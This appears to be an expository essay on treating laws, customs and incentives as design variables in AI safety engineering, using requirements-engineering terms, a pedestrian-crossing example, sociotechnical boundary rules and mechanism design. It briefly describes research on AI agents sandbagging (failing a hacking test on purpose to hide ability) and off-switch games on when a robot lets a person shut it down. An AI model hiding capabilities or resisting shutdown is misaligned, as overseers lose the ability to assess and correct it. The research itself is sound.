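# Whether social norms, laws and practices can be specified and controlled in AI safety engineering

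## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety engineering is the work of designing AI systems, and the arrangements around them, so that they do not cause unacceptable harm. Most of its methods deal with software and hardware, but the harm a system does also depends on how people near it behave, which is shaped by laws, customs, incentives and habits. For example, a driverless car may approach a signal-controlled crossing where people often walk against the light. Its engineer could try to change what the walkers do, such as with a fence, a fine or a shorter wait for the green signal. The engineer could also accept the habit as a fact and build a car that copes with it, or leave it out of the design and consider only lanes, signals and other vehicles. Engineers and their critics disagree about which of these options are open to a designer and which are proper.

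The car, the signal, the walkers, the traffic code and the police who may or may not enforce it make up a *sociotechnical system*, which needs technical parts, people and institutions together to perform its function. *Social dynamics* are the ways norms, laws, incentives and habits shape what people do, and the ways these change over time. AI researchers use "sociotechnical" in several senses, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes its formulations as inconsistent across the prominent subfields. The paper uses the term "sociotechnical gap" for the difference between the social outcomes designers intend and what technical methods achieve. Locating such a gap in a particular design requires more exact terms. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has had them since the 1990s.

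### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The terms come from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. The University of Waterloo's student page *Terminology* summarizes their definitions. The *machine* is the thing the engineers will build, and the *environment* is the part of the real world relevant to the project. Zave and Jackson divide statements about the environment into two kinds, named after grammatical moods. An *indicative* statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or regardless of it. An *optative* statement, named after the mood used for wishes, describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it.

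A *requirement* is optative, meaning it states what should become true in the world once the system is in use. A *specification* is also optative, but it covers only what the system itself must do, in terms an engineer can implement directly. A *domain assumption* is indicative, meaning it describes conditions in the system's surroundings that the designer relies on but does not bring about.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

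E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson takes care to distinguish this from the implication "if E and S, then R", which would be one more assertion about the environment and could itself be false. So if an engineer needs some extra fact about walkers to get from the car's behaviour to the walkers' safety, that fact has to go into E, where other people can check it. Zave, looking back on the work, is blunter: when it comes to requirements, the environment is the only thing.

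Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, had already applied the scheme to a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's first requirement is that entries never outnumber payments. The software cannot guarantee this directly, because it detects pushes on the barrier but not entries, and it can lock and unlock the barrier but cannot control whether anyone pays. Jackson and Zave therefore rely on three facts about the mechanism: every entry follows a push, the next visitor cannot push until the last has entered, and nobody can push a locked barrier. From these they derive a specification that the software can meet alone, which is to keep pushes from outnumbering coins by locking the barrier whenever the two counts are equal. They also assume that hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 more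 before the next push, so the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier.

Jackson and Zave allow a specification to mention only events that the machine shares with its environment, to constrain only events that the machine controls, and to depend only on what has already happened. An instruction that visitors shall pay, or that walkers shall wait for the green signal, breaks the second rule because the machine does not control what those people do. The turnstile software can at least keep people out, but a car can neither make someone on the kerb step into the road nor prevent them from doing so.

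Each term in E and R also needs a rule for recognising the thing it refers to, which Jackson calls a designation. His example of a missing designation is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve's position. At the crossing, someone has to decide whether a person with one foot in the gutter is "on the crossing", and whether a cyclist wheeling a bicycle is a walker. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the literature, repeats Zave and Jackson's warning against vague or abstract terms.

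### The crossing in these terms

Suppose first that the engineer trusts the signal. The design then comes to four statements.

- R: The car never hits a person on the crossing.
- S1: The car is on the crossing only while its own light is green.
- E1: The signal never shows green to cars and walkers at the same time.
- E2: People are on the crossing only while their own light is green.

S1, E1 and E2 together imply that the car and a person are never on the crossing at the same time, and R follows from that. The deduction is valid, but it has a false premise, because people often walk on red at this crossing. The car can meet S1 perfectly and still hit someone, and no test of the software against S1 would reveal the fault.

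The engineer might next go and watch the crossing. Say (the figures are illustrative) that people do walk against the light, but that nobody steps out in front of a car less than 20 metres away. Call this E3, and let it replace E2. The new specification, S2, has the car approach at no more than 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, and brake at 5 metres per second squared within half a second of anyone stepping out. The distance that a car needs to stop is

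d = vt + v²/2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres.

Fifteen is less than 20, so R follows again, as long as the road has enough grip and nothing hides the pedestrians from the sensors. These two conditions also belong in E.

E3 was true when the engineer wrote it down, but the car itself could make it false. Jackson foresaw this problem. The assumptions in E have to describe the environment as it will be with the machine in operation, and he names traffic patterns and human habits among the things that are notoriously hard to predict once a new system arrives. Walkers who learn that the car always stops may begin to step out when it is 12 metres away. The car would then cover 5 metres before the brakes act, leaving 7 metres in which to slow, and would hit the walker at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 7), about 5.5 metres per second (20 km/h). For the proof to hold, the engineer would have to cut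 the approach speed to about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h).

The engineer could instead try to make E2 true by adding a fence and gates that open only on green. The engineer would then be undertaking to ensure that "People are on the crossing only while their own light is green", instead of assuming it. Jackson calls this "environment engineering" and places it outside requirements engineering for software. His example is a lift whose owner wants the system to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No software can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because nothing connects the person who pressed the button with the person who left, so somebody would have to change the lift.

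A fine is less certain to work than a gate, which works as long as people do not climb it. The fine works only if walkers know about it, expect the police to catch them and care about the money. These conditions describe how people already behave, so even when a design is meant to change people, E still includes statements about them.

In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde sorts these assumptions more finely, into three kinds. An *expectation* prescribes what some person or thing in the environment should do, although the machine cannot enforce it; his example is that the driver shall press the accelerator to start. A *domain hypothesis* describes something that is true but may stop being true. A *domain property* holds because of natural law. "People shall wait for the green signal" is an expectation, the 20-metre habit is a hypothesis, and the physics of braking is a property. Van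 Lamsweerde adds that an expectation may need support, such as written procedures for people to follow. An engineer who puts E2 into the proof because the traffic code contains such a rule mistakes an expectation for a description.

### Three research fields on one road

In 1995, engineers could already choose between fitting the machine to a fixed environment and designing the two together. Jackson and Zave treated the environment as fixed in their paper, but noted that Martin Feather, Stephen Fickas and Robert Helm emphasised an environment that engineers "design" along with the machine. Jackson and Zave called both viewpoints legitimate and did not discuss the choice further.

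Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, found that AI research fields differ on whether social norms, laws and practices can be specified and controlled. They compare AI safety, which they present as a response to the fear that AI systems will outgrow human control; fair machine learning, which studies bias in automated decisions; and "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their label for research in robotics and control that accounts for human behaviour. One point of comparison, which they illustrate with automated vehicles, is which dynamics of the environment each field includes in its technical work.

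AI safety, on this account, works much like mechanism design, the part of game theory that chooses rules and incentives so that self-interested people produce a desired outcome. The designer fixes the outcome, is fairly indifferent to the behaviour that produces it, and transforms the domain to achieve it. For road traffic, this would mean modelling the entire roadway and then creating incentives for all road users so that their behaviour fits the model's specification.

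Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy start from the dynamics of the domain, whether physical, informational or social, and treat them as "sacrosanct". Dean and colleagues give two reasons. Some dynamics, like Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism, are natural and so beyond the designer's control. Others are "protected by law or custom and thus outside the system specification". In their road example, the engineer takes as given the laws of motion, the following distances between vehicles and human-factors evaluations of the road. The engineer then uses reachability analysis, which computes every state a system could enter, to prove that the car can avoid a crash.

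Fair machine learning, they write, takes a static view. It relies mostly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to classify new cases, and the usual form of that method doesn't account for feedback or change over time. With automated vehicles, for example, its practitioners might care more about recording where and how crashes happen, and about assigning responsibility, than about making crashes less likely.

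This is a useful way to lay out the options, but it is only a sketch of the three fields. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the communities are young, that their tastes "are not set in stone", and that identifying human-in-the-loop autonomy as a field is more speculative than identifying the other two. The sketch also dates from 2021, when they described AI safety as a nascent community with no conference of its own and gave OpenAI as an example of a research laboratory oriented to AI safety.

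Dean and colleagues' portrait of AI safety fits least well. They write that the field does not explicitly model a domain's dynamics, yet their road example starts by modelling all of them. To link the field with mechanism design, they cite, among other works, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formalism from 2016 in which a robot has to learn what a person wants while helping that person. The engineer designs the robot's side of the exchange and leaves the person's habits as they were. Andrus and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote *Axes*, remark that this formalism can serve both as mechanism design and as a kind of interface between user and robot. Designing incentives for everyone on a road is a far larger undertaking, and Dean and colleagues cite nobody who has proposed it.

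Andrus and colleagues also argue that the fields differ because each grew up around a particular danger: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and accident for human-in-the-loop autonomy. Engineers in the last field inherited from aerospace a culture of verifying safety with mathematical tools and physical redundancy. This background helps explain why they would start from fixed surroundings, but it gives no reason to treat customs as fixed.

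Dean and colleagues do not argue for this claim either. Their only citation for dynamics "protected by law or custom" is a 2019 paper by Roel Dobbe and colleagues on decentralising the control of power flow in electricity grids. Even if the claim holds for grids, the general version needs an argument from other work. The claim also groups the traffic code, which anybody can break, with physical laws such as Maxwell's, which nobody can. Law and custom may also conflict at a pedestrian crossing. Where walking on red is illegal but customary, an engineer cannot tell from the phrase "protected by law or custom" whether to leave the law or the custom alone. If "protected" means that the designer has no authority to interfere, then the reason for holding the custom fixed is a claim about rights and powers, whereas the physics of braking is fixed because nobody can alter it.

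### Two readings of "outside the specification"

In Zave and Jackson's vocabulary, the specification S covers only the machine, so everything about the walkers lies outside it, as does gravity. Calling the walkers' custom "outside the specification" therefore leaves open whether it appears in E or nowhere.

On one reading, the custom appears in E. The engineer models it and reasons from it but does not try to change it, as with the 20-metre habit in E3. A social dynamic treated this way is a *given dynamic*. On the other reading, the custom is an *unmodelled dynamic*, which appears nowhere in the design, either as a variable or as an assumption. The engineer who considers only lanes, signals and vehicles has left the custom unmodelled.

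Dean and colleagues lend support to both readings. They write that the dynamics ground the model and enter into the formal verification, which would make them given. But they also report that researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy may treat the human as an "un-modeled disturbance". In control theory, a disturbance is an outside influence that the controller has to withstand. The two readings can mix in practice. An engineer who treats walkers as a disturbance may still assume that none moves faster than, say, 3 metres per second. That limit is a domain assumption, so the walkers' speed is given, while their reasons for crossing on red, and any drift in those reasons, stay unmodelled. Andrus and colleagues describe a similar mixture in a lane change, where the car plans around what other drivers will probably do and falls back on a reachability criterion if their behaviour leaves the expected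 range.

If a dynamic is treated as given and later changes, engineers can find out, because the assumption is written down and a camera at the crossing will show whether people still leave 20 metres. An unmodelled dynamic has no written assumption to check. Deduction offers some protection, since a requirement about pedestrians cannot follow from statements that never mention them, and an engineer who tries to write out the proof will notice the gap. That protection fails if the requirement has been narrowed to match the model. For example, "the car never hits another vehicle" may follow from a design that leaves out pedestrians. Andrus and colleagues, borrowing from Selbst and colleagues' work on abstraction, call the failure to model the full system of interest the "framing trap".

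A fence, a fine, the length of the wait at the signal and the car's approach speed are *design variables*, meaning things the designer has both the power and the permission to set in order to meet the requirement. Which things count depends on who the designer is. A carmaker can set the approach speed but has no say over the signal, so for the carmaker the walkers' impatience is a given dynamic. The city's traffic department can shorten the wait and perhaps make people more patient. If the carmaker's proof assumes a wait of less than 30 seconds, it holds only as long as the city keeps the wait below that limit. Jackson makes the same point about machine and environment, which he calls relative terms. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the programs that will run on it are part of the environment, even though other engineers wrote them.

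## Which people and institutions belong to the system

Zave and Jackson draw the system boundary around the machine, which suits a carmaker because it delivers only the car. A city that wants a pedestrian crossing to work needs a wider boundary, because the result depends on the signal, the traffic code and pedestrians' willingness to wait. The city has to decide which of these are part of the system it is designing and which are part of the system's environment.

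Systems engineers have not agreed on how to decide which people and institutions belong to a system. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, illustrate the confusion in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* with a working paper from MIT's Engineering Systems Division. The MIT paper made society one of three defining dimensions of an engineering system and also called it the "context dimension". It let engineers treat economic, legal and political factors as external for some purposes and as part of the system for others. Kroes and colleagues ask which purposes justify which choice, and whose purposes count when several parties have a stake. They are wary of leaving the matter to professional habit, because habit follows the existing division of labour, which may itself be a problem.

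### A rule for drawing the boundary

Kroes and colleagues include in a system anything that is necessary for its intended function and can also be an object of design. They apply this rule to three examples of increasing scale. A tyre on an airplane's landing gear works without an operator or a supporting institution, so the system includes only hardware. An airplane needs a pilot, so its engineers have to treat the pilot as part of what they are designing and allow for what pilots can do. Civil aviation also needs air-traffic controllers, maintenance crews and check-in staff, as well as pilot training, licensing, insurance and law. Kroes and colleagues use the term "socio-technical system" only for this third example.

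Kroes and colleagues doubt that civil aviation would still be a system if an engineer kept it purely technical by counting only the hardware and treating everything else as context. A runway, a luggage-handling system and a booking system have no obvious technical relation to one another.

The scheme also allows for a system with institutions but no people, for which Kroes and colleagues put only a question mark. This category is probably empty. Even a driverless car depends on the traffic code, which works only as long as people write, teach and enforce it.

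Two years later, the same four philosophers applied the argument to intelligent transportation systems in road traffic, in *Modelling infrastructures as socio-technical systems* (Ottens, Franssen and colleagues, 2006). They report that systems engineers already counted human actors as parts of a system but treated social elements only as context. They argue that designers of a sociotechnical system must treat the social elements as parts of it too.

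### Four roles for people

The same person can be both inside and outside the system. Someone who drives her own car to work is inside it as the driver, because steering is a sub-function that the car needs, but outside it as the user who wants to get to work.

Kroes and colleagues separate these roles by asking whether a machine could replace the person. An autopilot can replace a pilot without changing the airplane's function, but replacing the passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd, because the airplane is for carrying passengers. Users also matter because, on this account, a technical artefact's function comes from people using its physical structure as a means to an end. If someone breaks a screwdriver by using it as a chisel, nobody can tell from the steel alone whether that use was improper. That depends on what the screwdriver's designers or users intended, and perhaps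 on convention.

In *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, the German philosopher of technology Günter Ropohl similarly divides action into physical execution, handling information and setting goals. He argues that machines can take over many of these functions, but not goal-setting. He traces the term "socio-technical system" to the Tavistock Institute in London, where researchers studying factory work in the late 1950s wanted to shape machines and working conditions together instead of fitting workers to the machines.

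People also design the system, or set the norms that its designers must follow. Kroes and colleagues place people in these roles outside the system, as traditional engineering does. For example, an airplane will still fly after the engineer who designed its wing has left the company.

The last role combines two of the others, because people in it both perform a sub-function inside the system and redesign the system. For example, air-traffic controllers might find a quicker way to space arrivals and teach it to new colleagues. They would still be doing their jobs, but the original designers' written procedure would no longer describe what happens. Kroes and colleagues call this a decisive break with traditional engineering practice, because design no longer comes from one central point outside the system.

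A safety proof can also stop applying when people within the system change how they work. When pedestrians learned to step out closer to the driverless car, an assumption about its environment became false, but the car still matched its specification. When controllers change their own procedure, they change the specification itself, and people outside the system may not have approved the change or even know about it. An engineer who wants to rely on a proof about such a system has to keep checking how the system currently works. Designers could forbid all changes from within, but experienced staff would then be unable to fix problems when the written procedure fails.

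### What "open to design" covers

Engineers do not design pilots. Kroes and colleagues write that training at most "redesigns" people, and they concede in a note that one may question whether people themselves can be designed, although their behaviour can. The pilot therefore belongs to the airplane system only if the rule is read loosely. A strict reading would exclude the pilot, which the rule was meant to avoid. But a loose reading would include anything that responds to training, publicity or a fine, and the walkers' habit of crossing on red may respond to all three.

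Kroes and colleagues add a narrower condition for rules and regulations, which count as part of the system to the extent that somebody introduced them specifically to keep the whole system functioning. Pilot licensing meets this condition, but the habit at the crossing does not, because nobody introduced it.

Many institutions have no designer, as Kroes and colleagues acknowledge. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) use "institution" to mean a formal or informal social rule, not an organisation. They say that institutions typically emerge from past interactions between people, though people can to some extent design them deliberately. Some sociotechnical systems, they say, have such complex dynamics that strictly speaking nobody can design them, but people can often still design interventions in them. This describes the city's position more exactly,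 since it can design a shorter wait at the signal even though it cannot design the custom of walking on red.

Even with a clear answer about what people can design, the rule needs a named designer, since the city can set the signal's timing and the carmaker cannot. Kroes and colleagues asked of the MIT paper whose purposes should settle the boundary, and their own rule invites the same question about whose design. (Whether a designer who is able to change a custom also has the authority to do so is a further matter.)

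An engineer who includes a person in the system also needs a model of what that person will do, and Kroes and colleagues find no unified approach to this. Sociologists and social psychologists mostly describe people as having dispositions that circumstances trigger. Economists describe them as choosing the available option with the best expected outcome. The two approaches can give different predictions for the same design. If the city doubles the fine for crossing on red, a walker who weighs time against money may start to wait, while one who crosses out of habit may keep crossing.

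### Whose function

The other half of the rule refers to the system's intended function, and Kroes and colleagues raise the main objection to it themselves. An airport, unlike a tyre, may not have a well-defined function, because its many stakeholders each have their own view of what it is for and in general none of them can impose that view on the others. Kroes and colleagues conclude that designers have to give up the idea of making and controlling such a system from one central view of its function. Together with redesign from within, this makes what they call "total design control" problematic.

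The crossing has the same difficulty on a small scale. If its function is to move as many cars as possible, it needs the people and rules that keep pedestrians off the road. If its function is to get pedestrians across quickly, it depends mainly on drivers' readiness to stop and the law that requires them to. An engineer who applies the rule correctly to each function gets two different systems on the same stretch of road.

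Disagreement of this kind shaped London's early electricity supply. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991) writes that early in the twentieth century Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations, while Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. Hughes attributes London's fragmentation to legislation, not poor engineering. Britain's engineers wanted only economic considerations to limit the size of a supply system. But local governments could not regulate or acquire a system that extended beyond their borders, and Parliament's laws protected their authority. The engineers saw parish boundaries as an obstacle to the system's function, whereas the parishes considered local control part of what a proper supply should provide.

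Hughes draws the boundary of a system differently from the Delft philosophers. In his 1987 account of large technical systems, as Kroes and colleagues summarise it, every component contributes to a common goal, and the environment consists of things that either affect the system or are affected by it, but not both. Physical artefacts, organisations, legislation and natural resources can all be components. In the later essay Hughes lists turbines and high-voltage grids alongside investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion, so a component need not be something people can design. The two tests therefore give different results for an undesigned custom that a system both depends on and alters. If a city relies on the walkers' 20-metre habit, Hughes's criterion would include the habit in the city's road system, while the narrower Delft condition would exclude it.

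Interaction is a good sign that an assumption may not last, but it is less useful for deciding what a designer should do. Kroes and colleagues also object to accounts that treat social and technical elements as similar nodes in one web, because they think this hinders the modelling of these systems. Hughes does distinguish people from the other components, as they are free to act. He also writes of "system builders", such as inventors, managers and financiers, who preside over the whole system. His London engineers had little such control, which fits the Delft view that no single party controls the system.

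Control can also grow as systems expand. The essay *Momentum* observes that they tend to incorporate important parts of their environment, as when large companies buy up their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. An airline's management may come to see a union as something to design, where it once saw the union as part of the airline's surroundings. Under the Delft rule, the airline's system would then be larger, although the flights and the people might be the same as before.

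Both tests work badly for bystanders. A driverless car can carry its passenger along an empty street, so the people on a crossing are not necessary for its function, and they contribute nothing to its goal. Adding "without hitting anyone" to the function does not change this, since an empty street satisfies that condition too. A boundary based on function identifies the people who make the system work, but a safety engineer also has to consider those it might hurt, who may appear only in the domain assumptions.

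### When some of the parts are artificial agents

Kroes, van de Poel and two colleagues wrote about systems made of artefacts, people and institutions. In 2020, van de Poel proposed that AI systems have two further building blocks, which Kudina and van de Poel restate. *Artificial agents* are non-human agents that have no intentions but can adapt in response to input from their surroundings. *Technical norms*, or technical rules, regulate how artificial agents interact with one another and with other technology, much as institutions regulate how people interact. For example, a car's driving software is an artificial agent, the speed limit in the traffic code is an institution, and the maximum speed in the car's program is a technical norm.

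Engineers can design an artificial agent but not a pilot, which should make the Delft rule easier to apply. But an agent that adapts while in use can also change the system from within. Kudina and van de Poel note that older sociotechnical systems learned too, but only through their human members. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that AI systems are harder to control than traditional sociotechnical systems because they are self-learning. This argument is strongest for software that keeps learning after its release. Many deployed language models keep the same parameters until their developer replaces them, so people still do the redesign, though often people the user never meets.

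Designers who add building blocks still have to work out how much of the surroundings to consider. Kudina and van de Poel give the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Whether the result is fair depends on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal.

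### Leaving out context by mistake

Every design leaves something out, and in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) try to identify when this does damage. They define a *misabstraction* as a representation that omits critical contextual information and becomes problematic when people put the resulting design back into its real setting. They look for misabstractions in four frames: the algorithm and its data, the people who operate it, the organisation around them, and the institutions (laws and norms) that govern all of these.

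De Troya and colleagues studied a tender from the Dutch public employment service, UWV, for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. They analysed the six of its 17 documents that dealt with system requirements. According to these documents, standardised data would improve the matches, but they set no measure of quality and no minimum standard. Caseworkers could send feedback about the results, but it was unclear whether they could see why the software had made a match. The documents covered privacy and security in detail but specified no way for jobseekers to complain and did not mention anti-discrimination law.

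De Troya and colleagues then trace how one omission could lead to others. If the tender does not mention discrimination law, it is less likely to require a test for bias, the supplier has no contractual reason to build one, and a jobseeker may get worse matches without anyone noticing. The researchers document a gap in what the supplier learned from the tender, but these consequences are a forecast because nobody had built the system yet. They also grant that UWV may already have a complaints procedure and may say that it obeys employment law in general.

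The missing law also shows why deciding where a system's boundary lies is separate from deciding what its model includes. Neither UWV nor its supplier can redesign anti-discrimination law, so by the Delft rule it lies outside the system they are building. They still have to include it in their model as a given, because only leaving it out would be a misabstraction. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that designers will find every such factor. They also stress that whoever has the power to draw the boundary decides what the others get to see, and may do so without knowing it.

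### Applying the rule to an AI agent

An AI agent, in the commercial sense, is a program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as sending messages or making payments. A company might set one up to order office supplies, using a language model rented from a developer. The agent reads employees' requests, compares sellers and pays from a company account. Its function is to buy what employees ask for, within a budget, and to pay only genuine sellers.

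An employee who asks the agent for forty chairs is its user, and in the role of giving it a task she is outside the system. If the agent needs her approval before it spends more than 1,000 euros, she also performs a check that the system's function depends on. The company can change the spending limit, the information on her screen and her training, so as an approver she is inside the system. The designer then has to account for how she actually behaves, including the chance that after fifty harmless orders she approves the next one without reading it. If she can tell the agent to skip the check for a favourite seller, she can also change the system's design.

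The company operates the agent. Its technical staff are designers outside the system while they write the agent's instructions and set its budget. Once the agent is running, the same staff may watch the payments and suspend the agent when something looks wrong, which puts them inside the system. They will probably also rewrite the instructions the day they find a problem. Few operators of such an agent are likely to stay outside the system for long.

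The developer's staff divide in a similar way. The researchers who trained the model are outside the system, like the designers of an airplane. Staff who keep the model running and look for misuse can belong inside, because they perform a sub-function that the agent needs every day. If they replace the model with a newer version, they redesign a system that the operator may have tested only with the old one. The operator can influence these staff through a contract but cannot redesign their work. They therefore belong inside only when the developer and operator design the system together, and an operator designing it alone has to take their conduct as given.

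With the regulator, it helps to separate the organisation from its rules. A regulator that writes standards for developers is setting norms for designers, which Kroes and colleagues count as an outside role. Suppose instead that the law forbids any software agent to make payments without a licence. Licensing is then as necessary to the purchasing agent as it is to civil aviation. It still lies outside the system for the company and the developer, because neither can design it, and they should record the licence conditions among their assumptions. For a legislature that is setting up a market in which such agents may trade, the licensing body and its rules are both inside. (How regulators and managers exercise control over a running system is a separate question.)

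A fraudster who sets up a false shop to deceive the agent is outside the system on any reading of the rule, because the agent can do its work without him and the company cannot train him. The company's engineers still need to write down what they assume he can do, since the approval step exists largely because of him.

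## Designing incentives, norms and rights for safety

Some harms come from the way several parties' choices combine, so improving one party alone can't prevent them. In *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, Bench-Capon considers two trains that run in opposite directions around a circular route and share one narrow tunnel. If both enter at once, they crash. Drivers who care most about safety, and who can't tell what the other will do, both stay out, and the railway stops. A rule that gives the westbound train priority gets them moving again, which better brakes would not do. The westbound driver can enter without fear, and the eastbound driver follows after a short wait and is still better off than with no rule.

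Examples like this one support treating social rules as design variables. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the priority rule makes a domain assumption true ("the other train stays out") that neither train's own specification could secure. People designed many of the rules that surround a new machine, such as the traffic code, for older machines. Even if an engineer leaves those rules unchanged, the behaviour they produce may change, because the new machine alters what people gain and lose by obeying them. Leaving the rules unchanged is therefore a decision that affects safety.

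Bench-Capon takes three ways of changing behaviour from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who imagined two machine gunners holding a position. Each gunner does better by running, whatever the other does, but if both run, the enemy captures both. The army could chain them to their guns, which removes the option of running. It could shoot deserters, which changes the consequences of running. Or it could train the gunners in loyalty to each other, which changes what they want. At the crossing, the corresponding measures would be a locked gate, a fine and a campaign to make people ashamed of walking on red.

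Making it impossible to break a rule lets an engineer prove that nobody reaches the forbidden state, but the proof only covers situations in the model. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. A fine leaves people free to break the rule in an emergency, but the designer then has to predict who will pay it and who will obey.

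### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is the theory of choosing rules by predicting how participants will respond to them. The designer knows what outcome she wants but lacks information that the participants have. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) sets out the standard definitions and applies them to AI regulation, with the regulator as the designer and the companies that provide AI models as the participants.

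Each participant has a *type* θ, which is her private information. A walker's type might be the value she puts on a minute of her time. The designer's goal is a *social choice function* f, which gives the desired outcome for every combination of types. For example, a city might want people to wait at the light unless they have an urgent reason to cross, such as a friend who has collapsed on the other side.

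The designer can't see the types, so she chooses a *mechanism*. This consists of the actions S that are open to each participant and a function g that turns the participants' actions into an outcome. At the crossing the actions are waiting and walking, and g includes the fine and the chance of getting it. A *strategy* s states which action each type will take. The strategies form an *equilibrium*, written s*, when nobody expects to gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. The mechanism *implements* f if

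g(s*(θ)) = f(θ) for every θ,

which means that people who pursue their own interests under these rules produce the outcome the designer wanted.

The *revelation principle* narrows the search for such rules. If any mechanism implements f, then so does a direct mechanism, in which participants report their types and have no reason to lie. The designer can therefore consider only mechanisms of this kind, because if none of them implements f, no other mechanism does.

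*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to AI agents whose preferences and capabilities the designer does not know. Its main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. Suppose a developer restricts every agent that does well on a hacking test. A skilled agent with aims of its own then gains by failing on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The designer needs rules under which the skilled agent prefers to show its ability. Bergemann, Koh and Morris work out which policies such rules can achieve, but they apply the results only to stylised examples and call the work preliminary.

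### Robots that defer to people

Dean and colleagues connected AI safety with mechanism design partly through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. In mechanism design terms, the person's knowledge is her private type. Because the reward is shared, the person benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, so the designer does not have to program either as a separate goal.

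*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) builds on this formalism to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision. Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance on it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the person allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by waiting and letting the person decide.

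This result depends on the person's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 once e exceeds 40%. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, which depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes that version as more rigorous but somewhat artificial. It recasts the problem as a signalling game, in which the robot's uncertainty comes from learning the person's preferences, and also studies what happens when sending a message has a cost.

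These games resemble mechanism design in that the person has private information, the designer wants the robot to do what the person would approve of, and the rules make deference the robot's best choice. However, a robot's designer also tries to choose the robot's preferences, while an economist designing an auction has to accept the bidders' preferences. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a similar point about property rights, which economists treat as a means of determining someone's rewards. Giving an AI "property rights" in this sense could simply mean training it on the rewards of the activity it takes part in. The games therefore provide little evidence about whether a designer can change the conduct of people, whose preferences she does not choose.

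### Fining the walkers

The crossing makes a better test, because there the designer has to influence people. Suppose that walking against the light saves a typical walker time worth $1, and that her expected injury cost is $0.80. Without a fine, she crosses. Now suppose that the police impose a $50 fine on 1% of the people who do this. The expected cost of crossing becomes

0.80 + 0.01 × 50 = $1.30,

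which is more than $1, so she waits.

Driverless cars that always stop then replace the ordinary traffic, and her expected injury cost falls to $0.10. Crossing now costs her 0.10 + 0.50 = $0.60, and she crosses again. To restore the old behaviour, the city needs a fine F such that

0.10 + 0.01F > 1,

which means that F has to exceed $90. With the old traffic, any fine above $20 was enough. The safer cars removed $0.70 of deterrence, and when the police catch only one offender in a hundred, the city has to add $70 to the fine to replace it.

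The city could instead keep the $50 fine and raise the chance of imposing it above 1.8%. It could also shorten the wait at the signal until crossing early saves less than $0.60. Bench-Capon notes that an authority has to increase a sanction when detection is uncertain. If the police caught one offender in a thousand, the fine would have to exceed $900.

Walkers also differ in how much they gain by crossing on red. Under a $90 fine, the expected cost of crossing is $1, so someone who saves $2 by crossing still crosses. This may be acceptable where a payment makes up for the harm. Bench-Capon gives the example of a library fine, which works as a charge for keeping a book longer and can leave both the library and the reader content. He contrasts this with the train crash, for which no fine could compensate, so the sanction has to deter everyone who lacks an exceptional reason. The same applies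 to a requirement that the car never hits anyone. The city therefore can't rely on the assumption that "people wait for green" if it sets the fine to deter only the typical walker.

### Testing rules on simulated agents and on people

A city can do this calculation on paper for one walker, but not for an economy in which many people work, trade and adjust to one another. Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated a small economy in *The AI Economist* (2020). Simulated workers gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that raise its reward. The workers' reward depends on their income after tax. A simulated government learns at the same time, and its reward depends on how well its tax schedule combines equality with productivity.

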